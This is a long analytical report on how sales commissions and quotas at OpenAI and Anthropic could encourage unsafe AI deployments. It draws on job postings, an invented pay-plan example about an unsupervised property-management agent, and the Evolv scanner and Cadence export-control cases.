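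## How OpenAI and Anthropic pay their salespeople

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its sales pay plan, so outsiders have to infer it from job postings and from what two sales leaders have told the software industry. These sources show that both companies have moved towards the usual software model of quotas and commission, and roughly when. They reveal much less about whether a salesperson earns as much from an unsafe deal as from a safe one.

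### OpenAI drops its no-commission policy

In December 2025 SaaStr, which publishes advice for people who sell business software, reported that OpenAI paid no sales commission, drawing on an interview with Maggie Hott, the OpenAI sales leader who built the team for ChatGPT Enterprise. Salespeople on commission tend to hoard deals, fight over territories and avoid helping colleagues, whereas OpenAI's salespeople passed a deal to whoever could serve the customer best. SaaStr conceded that going without commission is easier for a company that can offer high salaries and valuable shares instead.

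None of these reasons concerns safety. If they are OpenAI's only reasons, it could introduce commissions later without thinking that it was giving up a safeguard.

OpenAI may never have meant its full-salary policy to last. In *Building Top-Performing Sales Orgs*, Hott recommended starting a sales team on full salary, as OpenAI had done, because early salespeople are in effect doing research on users. Commission could come later, if it was carefully designed. When Slack, her former employer, wanted new customers, it gave new customers a 75% weight in its sales pay, and "behavior followed incentives".

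Job postings suggest that the change came in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Account Director, Digital Natives Growth* (2026), posted in May, listed no commission. By early July, its *Sales Manager, Enterprise Digital Natives* and *Account Director, Oil & Gas* both listed commission.

| Date posted or archived, 2026 | Role at OpenAI | Advertised base pay | Commission listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Account director, large enterprise | $280,000–350,000 | No |
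| 14 May | Account director, digital natives | $290,000 | No |
| 2 July | Sales manager, digital natives | $240,000–252,000 | Yes |
| 10 July | Account director, oil and gas | $189,000–240,000 | Yes |
| 3 September | Account director, technology | $430,000–480,000 | No |
| 27 September | Account director, large enterprise | $189,000–240,000 | Yes |

The large-enterprise job is the best comparison because its title stayed the same. In January it paid $350,000 in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, and less for remote staff. By September the salary was $110,000 to $161,000 lower, and the job came with commission. If OpenAI wanted a salesperson who met her target to earn the same total as before, commission would make up 31% to 46% of her pay. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have raised total pay or started hiring less senior people under the same title. A share that large would still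 be far above the share of pay that Wells Fargo's bankers received in bonuses, and close to the 50% in the hypothetical software plan.

The technology job does not fit the pattern. Some salespeople may still have been on salary alone in September. Or the figure may already include commission, although the posting calls it base pay. If salary and target commission were equal, the total would be twice the salary, and $480,000 is exactly twice $240,000. OpenAI's postings without commission also mentioned performance bonuses for eligible employees, so its salespeople may have had some variable pay even then.

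At the end of July OpenAI was still hiring people to run the new system. Its *Compensation Operations Manager* is responsible for quotas, sales credits, exceptions and payouts, and for "scalable commission policies". The programmes cover technical success and partnership staff as well as sales. Technical success staff help customers get the product working, so they are among the people most likely to notice that a customer has given an AI system too much access. If their pay rises with usage, they have the same reason as salespeople to keep quiet about it.

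OpenAI's *GTM Incentive Design* (GTM stands for "go to market", meaning sales and related work) makes another employee responsible for governing quotas, including changes during the year, and for judging how well the incentives work. The sales manager inspects her team's deals and also receives commission. Her job posting doesn't state what the commission depends on, but if it depends on the team's sales, the first person to review a doubtful deal will profit from approving it.

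### Anthropic's "shadow targets"

Anthropic has linked sales pay to results for longer than OpenAI has. A May 2024 job posting for an enterprise account executive listed on-target earnings of $280,000 to $400,000, including "sales bonuses". But Kelly Loftus, Anthropic's head of sales to startups, told a SaaStr conference, apparently in 2025, "We still don't really have quotas. We have shadow targets."

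Loftus's reason was that nobody could forecast demand, which depended on how good the next model turned out to be. A co-founder of FAL, which hosts image and video models, told the same audience that FAL had considered a quota that would double its sales in a year, but sales grew by about half while it was still interviewing candidates to run the sales team. Loftus does not seem to have defined a shadow target, which is probably a figure that managers watch but do not formally use to set pay.

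Anthropic was soon hiring people to build a more formal system. In July 2025 its posting for a *Senior Variable Compensation Manager* described the job as the company's "first dedicated variable compensation professional". By November it was advertising for an *Incentive Compensation Partner*, whose duties included tracking how much of their quotas salespeople had met, calculating commissions and helping to set the quotas. By January 2026 it had also posted openings for a *Finance Variable Compensation Lead*, who would design pay to align salespeople's behaviour with the company's strategy, and an *Incentive Compensation System Engineer*, who would program the rules for crediting sales into software. That month Anthropic also stated on its careers site that its pay ranges for sales jobs included target commissions or bonuses.

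Loftus's account and the job postings may both be accurate, since Loftus ran one team and was probably speaking before most of the postings appeared. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic used informal targets while its sales were unpredictable and introduced quotas as the sales force grew. Staff who sell to startups could still be exempt.

### What the companies have not disclosed

There seems to be no public record of either company's commission rates, whether the rates rise as a salesperson sells more, or how many salespeople the plans cover. The dates above show when each company was advertising commission or hiring people to manage it, not when a plan took effect.

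No posting mentions a safety condition on pay. Several mention compliance, but only in the sense of paying staff correctly. Anthropic, for instance, wants payouts to follow the plan documents and company policy. The closest to a safety condition is in the July 2025 posting, where Anthropic wants pay to align performance with its mission of building safe and beneficial AI. That aim is so broad that Anthropic could claim to meet it without withholding pay from anyone.

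These postings don't mention a safety condition, but that is weak evidence that none exists. GSK's rule against paying bonuses on suspicious sales would probably not have appeared in an advertisement for a payroll specialist. Either company could settle the question by publishing its conditions for earning commission, while keeping the rates secret.

Anthropic's stock market filing has not so far settled how the company pays its salespeople. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing of November 2026, covers revenue, customers and risks in detail but not sales pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies people who could ask for a safety condition on that pay. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board.

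### The pressure behind the plans

Both sales forces grew quickly. Hott joined a team of fewer than ten at OpenAI in 2023. When the company later merged its two sales organisations, they had 500 people, most of whom had been there only a few months. Everyone then had to learn to sell a product they had not sold before. Anthropic went from fewer than ten people to more than 150 in 18 months, though SaaStr is inconsistent about whether these figures cover the startup team or the whole sales organisation.

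New salespeople may not know what a product can't do. OpenAI (2025) described staff who spent an hour preparing for a half-hour call, and product experts overwhelmed by hundreds of customer questions a week. It responded with an AI assistant that briefs salespeople and answers questions about the products. This could reduce mis-selling, because a salesperson who can check a limitation in seconds has less reason to guess, and experts review samples of the answers every week. But OpenAI also had its top salespeople shape the assistant so that it would spread their habits, and if "top" means those who sell the most, some of those habits may be bad.

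The two companies are also competing for the same large customers and preparing to go public. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of November OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its target. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's guiding measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. He also told them to plan for six months instead of two years.

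Brockman's memo covered the whole company and, as reported, did not mention sales pay. He also promised to continue some long-term work. But under this measure, a safety review that delays a contract by three months looks more expensive, even if the customer eventually signs for the same amount.

OpenAI has also changed its sales leaders often. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August 2026 after nine months. In *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, Garfinkle (2026) cited a colleague's sources, who suggested that the company had let her go. OpenAI (2026) announced that she was leaving for other opportunities. The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* reported that the head of sales in the Americas left a week after Dresser, after five months.

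OpenAI praised Dresser's successor, Dali Rajic, for his experience with "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations". But the company was advertising commission more than a month before it announced his appointment, so the policy probably did not begin with him. An executive who stays for less than a year can set a quota and leave before anyone learns what salespeople did to meet it.

Business customers mostly pay for what they use, so most of the revenue from them arrives after they sign the contract. Anthropic's existing customers recently spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, with an average of about $2.2 million. One average account would cover almost three-quarters of the $3 million quota in the invented plan, so losing it would make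 the quota much harder for a salesperson to meet.

Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate doesn't separate dangerous uses from ordinary breaches of contract, and many of these customers may have signed up online without meeting a salesperson. Still, it indicates how much revenue strict enforcement could cost Anthropic, and a salesperson on usage-based commission would lose commission if a customer lost access.

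Slower growth could make quotas harder to meet. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to Sacra. If its managers had set third-quarter quotas by assuming that second-quarter growth would continue, the sales force as a whole would have reached only 60% of them. There is no evidence that they did, but Microsoft reportedly had to lower growth targets for some AI products after many of its salespeople missed them.

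### One customer and four pay plans

An invented example shows how different pay plans could affect the same sale. A company manages 50,000 rented flats and receives 300,000 repair requests a year. It wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software, to read tenants' messages, decide what is urgent, book contractors and charge tenants for damage. It asks for the agent to have full access to its booking and billing systems, with nobody approving individual actions. The developer could instead supply a supervised agent, but the company's staff would have to approve every booking and charge, and they can handle only 100,000 requests a year.

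The salesperson has a quota of $3 million and has sold $2.9 million by the end of October. She earns 5% on sales up to the quota and 10% beyond it, and her rate goes back to 5% in January. The customer pays $2 for each request the agent handles, so the supervised agent would bring in $200,000 a year and the unsupervised one $600,000.

Under the outcome plan, the customer instead pays $3 for each request that the agent closes without help from staff. The unsupervised agent closes 200,000 requests a year, which again comes to $600,000. Under the last plan, she earns a salary and owns one-millionth of the company, which investors value at 25 times its yearly revenue. By Constantin's figures, OpenAI has been seeking about the same multiple.

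| Pay plan | Her gain from the first year, supervised agent | Her gain from the first year, unsupervised agent | Does the sale take her to her quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on contract value | $15,000 | $55,000 | Yes, with either agent |
| Commission on usage | $10,000 | $30,000 | Only with the unsupervised agent |
| Commission on outcomes | $0 | $30,000 | Only with the unsupervised agent |
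| Salary and equity | About $5 | About $15 | She has no formal quota |

The salesperson has a financial reason to prefer selling the unsupervised agent, because the accelerator, a higher commission rate on sales above quota, applies to all of the additional $400,000. She would meet her quota with either version. Once the customer has signed, she earns nothing more if the agent receives further permissions, at least until she can sell another contract. She also has no financial reason to find out whether the agent works.

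If her quota is based on usage, she needs heavy use of the agent before the end of December. Two months of supervised work would bring in about $33,000, well short of her $100,000 quota. Two months of unsupervised work would just meet it, but only if the agent starts on all 50,000 flats on 1 November. If the company spent November testing the agent on one building, she would miss her quota. A usage plan therefore moves the pressure from the signing, where a contract-value plan puts it, to the launch, when a careful customer should go slowly.

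The salesperson also continues to gain after the launch. Her commission rises if the company lets the agent chase late rent as well, or removes a remaining approval step. She may even gain from the agent's mistakes, because a customer who pays by the amount of text the model processes also pays for failed attempts.

This conflict could arise in more dangerous places than a block of flats. OpenAI's oil and gas salesperson helps energy companies find uses for AI in field operations, predictive maintenance and safety, and deals with operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The job includes helping customers deploy AI "safely and effectively", but also meeting a target for usage revenue. The job posting lists commission separately without linking it to the target, though the two are probably linked.

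OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* notes that the developer then bears the cost of failed attempts. The terms are not public, and nothing suggests OpenAI pays its salespeople on the same basis. A salesperson paid this way would lose money by selling an agent that didn't work, which is an advantage over commission on usage.

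Charging for successful outcomes is most established in customer support, where Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves. Zendesk charges only after a language model has confirmed the resolution, within 72 hours, and charges nothing when its agent passes the customer to a person, according to The Next Web. These terms are fair to the buyer, but defining success this way creates a danger because the seller earns most when no human is involved.

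In the example, the supervised agent earns the salesperson nothing because staff take part in every request. If the company made the unsupervised agent more cautious, so that it passed another 50,000 requests a year to staff, annual revenue would fall by $150,000 and the salesperson would end December $25,000 short of her quota. The measure can also miss serious errors. If the agent wrongly charges a tenant for damage and the tenant pays without complaining, the request counts as closed.

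The unsupervised agent may still be the better product, since a tenant with a burst pipe at three in the morning would rather get a plumber at once than wait for an office to open. But under all three commission plans, the salesperson earns at least $20,000 more from selling the unsupervised agent, whether or not it is better. The $10,000 expected penalty for an unsuitable sale, assumed in the earlier calculation, would be too small to offset that difference.

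Withholding commission on the extra revenue until an independent reviewer has approved the wider permissions, as suggested earlier, would reduce the conflict if quota credit were withheld too. Before approval, the salesperson would earn $15,000 under the contract-value plan, or $10,000 under the usage plan, whichever agent the customer chose. The outcome plan would need a separate reward for supervised work. She would still want the reviewer to approve the permissions, but she could no longer earn the extra money by avoiding the review.

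### Why a salaried seller might still push the deal

Before OpenAI paid commission, its salespeople's shares gave them almost no reason to favour an unsafe deal, though they may have had other reasons. In the example, choosing the unsupervised agent adds about $10 to the value of the salesperson's stake. The shares are just as weak a deterrent, since a disaster that took $1 billion off the company's value would cost her $1,000.

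Her job is worth far more to her than the change in her shares. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and would forfeit another $300,000 of unvested shares if dismissed. If missing an informal target makes dismissal five percentage points more likely, missing it costs her $30,000 on average, as much as the full commission on the unsupervised agent under the usage plan. Generous equity increases this pressure because she has more to lose. Wells Fargo's bankers also had good reason to fear dismissal, although their bonuses were small.

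OpenAI's salespeople also worked under scrutiny before they earned commission. Hott describes a message channel for lost deals, which she saw at Slack, Webflow and OpenAI. When a loss appeared, senior managers and engineers rushed to ask what had gone wrong. This is a sensible way to learn about a product's faults, but unless the developer recorded refusals separately, a salesperson who turned away the property company because of its plans might appear in the same channel as one who had been outsold.

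SaaStr also reported that Hott wants every pilot to end in a sale and that a team that regularly loses pilots has a broken process. A pilot should be able to show that a product is unsuitable. If managers treat every such result as the salesperson's failure, she has a reason to choose easy tests, even on a fixed salary.

The pressure can extend to the people who check deals. Hott recommends giving every employee a bonus, and at Slack those bonuses depended on revenue and customer adoption. An AI developer that copied this would cut its safety reviewers' pay whenever they refused a large customer. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does so, but both offer equity to staff outside sales, so reviewers may also want revenue to look strong before a stock market listing.

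A salaried salesperson loses less than one on commission when she passes a deal to a colleague who understands the customer's industry, or tells a reviewer about her doubts, provided that her managers don't punish her for the lost revenue. SaaStr did not report what happened to Anthropic salespeople who missed their shadow targets, so it is unclear whether the company's salespeople had this freedom.

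## Evolv: AI weapons scanners sold to schools

OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings describe how the companies want to sell, but don't show what their salespeople tell customers. Outsiders know more about Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that makes AI weapons scanners, because a federal agency and the company's own directors investigated its sales. The agency alleged that Evolv made unsupported claims about its scanners. The directors found that staff had hidden the terms of some sales from the company's accountants. There seems to be no public evidence that commissions or quotas caused either problem.

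### What schools were told

Evolv's main product, Express, is a scanner that people walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and material of the objects they are carrying, and software then flags those that might be weapons. According to Evolv's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), customers had about 6,100 scanners at the end of 2024. Most customers had signed multiyear contracts, typically for four years, that they could not cancel.

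In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving its customers by promising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv had also claimed that its Express scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector and would cut labour costs by 70%. School systems made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools had its scanners.

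The promises to catch every weapon and to ignore harmless items conflict, because raising the scanner's sensitivity catches more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops or water bottles. As *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises, the FTC's complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that higher settings improved detection but raised the false alarm rate to as much as 50%. A salesperson could therefore demonstrate few false alarms at one setting and good detection at another, and leave a school to assume it would get both at once.

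In October 2022, according to the FTC, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at school. Officials there raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In a school of 1,000 students, that rate would mean about 500 unnecessary searches every morning, or more than four hours of staff time at 30 seconds each. To get everyone inside within half an hour, the school would need nine people just for the searches, so the scanners would be unlikely to save much on labour.

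In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that customers might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and pass harmless items around the scanner by hand, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

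Evolv advertised a test of its scanners by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". Ferguson noted the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. If the allegation is true, a school that checked a salesperson's claims against the report would still have been relying partly on Evolv.

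Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products and was concerned only with past marketing, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reported. But a claim to detect all weapons is a claim about efficacy. The FTC did not try to take the scanners off the market, and a scanner that misses some knives may still be better than an unguarded door. Some customers remained satisfied, and Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quoted one who hoped to buy more scanners. Satisfaction is weak evidence that a security product works, though, because a school seldom learns about the weapons its scanner missed.

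### The right to cancel

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case and settle it. A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024, and the order is part of the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The order bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results. Evolv must have evidence for any claim on these subjects from objective tests of the product, conducted by qualified people using methods generally accepted in their profession.

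Evolv also had to offer schools and districts that signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 60 days to cancel. The offer excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more scanners over 45 days after first using them. The FTC probably thought that schools that ran a long pilot or later bought more scanners had seen how they performed. That reasoning is less convincing for a large district that bought 15 scanners at once without a trial.

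Schools that cancelled got no refund, so a school that signed a four-year contract in January 2023 and left in January 2025 would still have paid for two years. Ferguson explained that the law the FTC used allows it to stop a company's future conduct but, under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, not to recover money for past violations. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the case but not the right to cancel, which Holyoak thought went beyond the FTC's powers under that law.

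Two terms of the order affect salespeople directly. For eight years, Evolv must give a copy of the order to everyone who helps market its products and get a signed acknowledgement. The FTC may also send people posing as customers, which lets it check what salespeople say. The order does not require Evolv to change how it pays salespeople, and pay plans are not on the list of records it must keep.

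### Sales terms kept from the accountants

Evolv sells through its own staff and dozens of resellers. In September 2024 a committee of its independent directors began a separate investigation into the company's sales practices. The committee found that some sales, including sales to one of Evolv's largest resellers, depended on "extra-contractual terms and conditions", meaning terms outside the written contract.

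Such terms can change when a company may record revenue, or whether it may record it at all. Suppose a reseller signs a contract in December for $1 million of scanners, and a salesperson promises by email that the reseller need not pay until it finds customers. An accountant who sees only the contract may record $1 million in December, although the reseller has not really committed to buying anything. Evolv's annual report does not describe the actual terms. Investors who sued Evolv alleged that it had recorded millions of dollars from unpaid trial deals, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

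The committee concluded that certain staff had engaged in misconduct over these sales and had not told the accounting department about some of the terms. The board's audit committee and the outside auditor, PwC, did not know about those terms either, though some accounting staff had seen signs of them. In July 2024 someone raised the matter internally, and senior finance and accounting staff learned of it but did not alert the audit committee or PwC before Evolv filed its second-quarter accounts on 8 August. As at Wells Fargo, people in a control function had part of the information and did not pass it to those who could act on it.

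Evolv announced the problem on 25 October and reported itself to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Will Redo Two Years of Financials* (2024). Its share price fell about 40% in a day. The board dismissed the chief executive the following week, but said it had been reviewing the company's leadership for months before it knew of the sales issue, according to ABC News' *Security tech company Evolv fires its chief executive*. The chief financial officer resigned in November. Four other employees, including people from sales, accounting and finance, resigned or lost their jobs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Technology announces the results of its internal investigation*.

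Evolv corrected its accounts from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024. It first estimated that it had recorded $4–6 million of revenue too early or wrongly, and later put the net figure at about $3.1 million. This is small compared with the $80.4 million it had reported for 2023 alone, and most of it was real revenue recorded too soon. Some larger shifts between quarters offset each other in the net figure. The correction raised revenue for the first quarter of 2023 from $18.6 million to $20.1 million, probably because Evolv had counted some of those sales in 2022.

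The investors settled for $15 million, about 9% of the most they estimated they could have won, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc*.

Other shareholders sued the directors and managers on the company's behalf. The defendants denied the claims. The parties agreed to settle in August 2026, and a final hearing is due on 21 October. Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that the company would pay nothing and its insurers would pay $1.275 million in legal fees. According to Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026), the company would create a compliance committee, and its general counsel would monitor compliance training for sales and marketing staff. A representative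 of the sales department would also join the committee that reviews the company's public disclosures, which could help because sales staff are the most likely to know about informal promises. The notice lists no change to how Evolv pays its salespeople.

### Did sales pay cause either problem?

Evolv paid commission. Its accounts include a "commission asset", which is commission on contracts Evolv has won but not yet counted as an expense. The corrected figure rose from $5.7 million in June 2022 to $9.8 million in March 2023. Evolv corrected some commission figures under the same heading as its revenue, so at least some of the affected sales probably earned someone a commission. The accounts do not show who received it, at what rate, or whether it depended on a quota.

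The FTC's announcement, the court order and the directors' published findings do not cite pay as the reason for the misconduct. *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Buchan, 2024), one of the investors' lawsuits, does not either, and concentrates on what executives told the market about growth. Officials also do not seem to have described the sellers' incentives in any later case of AI mis-selling.

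Commissions were probably not the main cause of the claims made to schools. The claims appeared in Evolv's marketing, and Evolv says in its annual report that marketing content generally goes through "a thorough review process". A salesperson on a flat salary would have used the same brochures. Commissions could have tempted some salespeople to make stronger claims in conversation, or to leave out the scanners' problems with knives, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

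The hidden terms look more like the work of people with a target to meet. Software salespeople are known to time deals to suit their commission plans, and a promise outside the contract is one way to get a signature by a deadline. A salesperson might have wanted commission, but her manager might also have had a team target, and executives might have wanted to report faster growth. Evolv indicated in its annual report that the corrections required it to check whether executives had received incentive pay they should return. The rule requiring this check applies to executives whether or not anyone did wrong.

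The hidden terms also harmed investors, and nothing suggests that they made any school less safe. They matter for AI sales because the people who were supposed to review the deals did not catch them. A deal desk that reads only the contract would miss a salesperson's private promise that the AI developer will loosen a safeguard after the customer signs.

### Evidence that would settle the question

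To tie an unsafe AI deployment to sales pay, an investigator would have to show that the salesperson would probably have acted differently under another pay plan. The investigator would start with the plan, which should show when a sale counts, where the thresholds are and whether the salesperson keeps her commission if the customer cancels. The investigator would also need the salesperson's sales total on the day of the deal, her manager's targets and a record of what happened to colleagues who missed their targets, because the threat of dismissal may matter more than the bonus, as it probably did at Wells Fargo.

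The next step is to compare the timing of deals with the dates on which quotas end. Suppose a developer signs 240 large contracts in a year, and reviewers who do not know what anyone earned later judge which of them were unsuitable:

| When the customer signed | Contracts | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of a quarter, taking the salesperson past her quota | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Last week of a quarter, other contracts | 40 | 4 (10%) |
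| Any other time | 180 | 9 (5%) |

In the last weeks of the four quarters, 12 of 60 contracts (20%) were unsuitable, compared with 5% at other times. This difference alone would not show that commission was the cause, because the company's own reporting periods usually end on the same dates as its commission periods. A company trying to meet its revenue targets can create the same pattern without paying any commission. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a US court found that RTI Surgical, a medical technology company, had shipped customers' orders early, in a case about meeting quarterly revenue targets.

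The difference between 40% and 10% is stronger evidence, since both groups of contracts had the same company deadline. But salespeople just short of their quotas may differ from the rest, and 20 contracts is a small sample. The best evidence would come from a developer that changed the pay of some salespeople and not others, as the American bank did with its loan officers.

Internal messages can show what a salesperson knew and why she acted. If an engineer wrote that the system failed on handwriting, and she replied that she needed the signature by Friday to meet her quota, she would have trouble claiming ignorance or another motive. Messages from the time are more reliable than interviews after a scandal, when people have reasons to blame the quota or their boss. They can still mislead, because salespeople constantly talk about their quotas, even when the sale is a good one. An investigator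 should also read the messages about suitable deals.

Usually only the company, a regulator or the opposing side in a lawsuit can get this evidence, and a settlement often keeps it private. In the Evolv case, the shareholders' lawyers received board-level documents from the investors' lawsuit, but board papers would seldom show how close a salesperson was to her quota. An AI developer could easily record this with every large contract on the day the customer signs.

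## Cadence: export screening that relied on the sales staff

The criminal case against Cadence Design Systems includes official figures on what salespeople earned from an illegal customer, which the Evolv case lacks. Cadence, based in California, sells software and hardware that engineers use to design computer chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break US export controls by supplying a Chinese military university. Cadence was not selling AI, but AI developers also need a sales gate that establishes who the customer really is, and Cadence's got this wrong for more than five years.

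In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted that a long statement of facts was true and promised not to contradict it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, includes emails between executives in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*. The two documents are strong evidence against the company, but they don't name the employees involved, who have not answered that evidence in court.

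### The university and its other name

The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. An American company needs a licence to export controlled products to anyone on the list. In February 2015 the department added the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. The university had used American components in its Tianhe supercomputers, and US officials believed these machines helped to simulate nuclear explosions.

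Central South CAD Center, a customer of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, was the university under another name. Between September 2015 and September 2020, the subsidiary sold or lent it chip-design tools 56 times, without a licence. The tools were worth $45.3 million in total.

Local sales staff dealt directly with the university, emailing prices and contracts to its professors and visiting its campus, where technicians installed Cadence's hardware. One technician called the site a "military based campus". In March 2016, a regional sales director noted in slides for a sales meeting that the United States had embargoed the university. Some employees hid the connection to the university from colleagues by controlling how they referred to the customer in emails and reports.

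The sales staff who knew did not tell Cadence's export compliance staff. Until 2019, one officer was responsible for the whole export control programme. This officer had emailed a warning the day the university was added to the list, and had trained salespeople in China to report warning signs such as a customer's military links.

In emails in 2016 and 2017, the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told more senior executives that the customer designed chips for the Tianhe supercomputers, which had led to the university's listing. One replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." The emails do not show that this executive knew about the listing, but anyone in compliance who read them would have had good reason to ask questions.

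### Five checks on one customer

| Check | What Cadence relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | A name and address in the subsidiary's database | The name was not on the Entity List until 2022, and the address did not exist |
| Reports of warning signs | Sales staff | Those who knew kept quiet |
| Request for a letter of assurance, January 2019 | The customer's own word | Sales continued |
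| Credit reviews, 2011–2020 | Mainly the customer's payment history | Finance staff approved further sales |
| Review of Chinese customers, 2020 | Public records and Cadence's own files | Cadence ended the relationship |

Cadence's export screening failed because it relied on information about the customer from people who gained from the sale. The customer's name and address looked harmless, and the customer had no reason to admit who it was. To learn more, the export control officer depended on salespeople to report their own customer. Insurers made the same mistake when they let Insys's staff describe the patients who would take its opioid.

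The finance department came closest to finding the truth about the customer. In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. In nine years of credit reviews, Cadence had never seen the customer's accounts. A finance vice president suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed. The finance staff wanted to know whether the customer would pay, and they did not tell the compliance staff that they had found no public information about a buyer of millions of dollars' worth of chip-design tools.

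New US rules on sales to foreign military users prompted the review in 2020. Compliance staff could find no public record of the customer, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses and showed that its hardware was on the campus. Cadence stopped selling to the customer that September. The reviewers did not need a salesperson's help to find this, so Cadence could have caught the problem years earlier by comparing its delivery and support records with the list. An AI developer has similar records, including account users' email addresses and their technical support questions.

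Three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, downloaded Cadence software after Cadence had stopped doing business with them. The fault in this case was that Cadence's systems had not fully closed their access. Most of the downloads were useless without licence keys, which Cadence had withheld, but a seller that refuses a customer also needs to shut off the customer's existing access.

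### The transfer to Phytium

Once Cadence knew who the customer was, it agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a legally separate company, verified its addresses and got a written promise that nobody on the list would use the products. But the old customer and Phytium shared staff, and the old customer's head had already told a Cadence executive that the two were effectively the same.

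This failure is more worrying than the first, because concealment by salespeople in China cannot explain it. In November 2020 a colleague sent Cadence's deputy general counsel a discussion about equipment still on loan to the old customer. The lawyer asked whether failing to resolve the matter could reduce revenue from a new hardware deal, and noted that the two customers were related. Cadence transferred software and designs until February 2021, the month it received a subpoena from the Bureau of Industry and Security. It stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before the government added Phytium to the list.

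### What the sellers earned

Cadence admitted that four of the sales employees involved earned commissions that encouraged them to meet quotas. In 2020, commission that may have come from this customer made up almost half of the account executive's total pay. For the three managers above the account executive, the share was between 0.47% and 1.44%.

These figures don't prove that commission caused the sales. The plea agreement describes the commissions as only "potentially attributable" to the customer, covers just one year of them, and gives no rates or quotas. The bureau's order does not discuss commission. The year may also have been unusual. In November 2020, a sales director wrote that the customer had placed almost $20 million of orders that year, whereas the illegal exports totaled $45.3 million over five years.

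The account executive still had a strong financial reason to keep the customer, so commission is a plausible motive for him or her, but it is a weak one for the managers. A manager with a hypothetical total pay of $400,000 would have received between about $1,900 and $5,800 from this customer, yet at least one of the three managers helped to hide the connection. The vice president for Asia Pacific complained in 2016 about losing business to competitors, which suggests that the wish to keep a large customer also mattered.

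The plea agreement requires Cadence to reward compliance appropriately and discipline violations, but does not require it to change its sales commissions. Cadence dismissed one of the managers in February 2021. The account executive stayed until September 2024, four years after Cadence stopped selling to the customer.

### AI chips that reached China

Companies also need a licence to export the most advanced AI training chips to China, and several recent criminal cases concern people who allegedly sent them there without one. In some, the sellers themselves are accused. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, announced charges over servers containing such technology. The defendants are a sales manager in Taiwan, an outside contractor and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker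 Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and the sales manager directed the orders of a Southeast Asian company that served as a front, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

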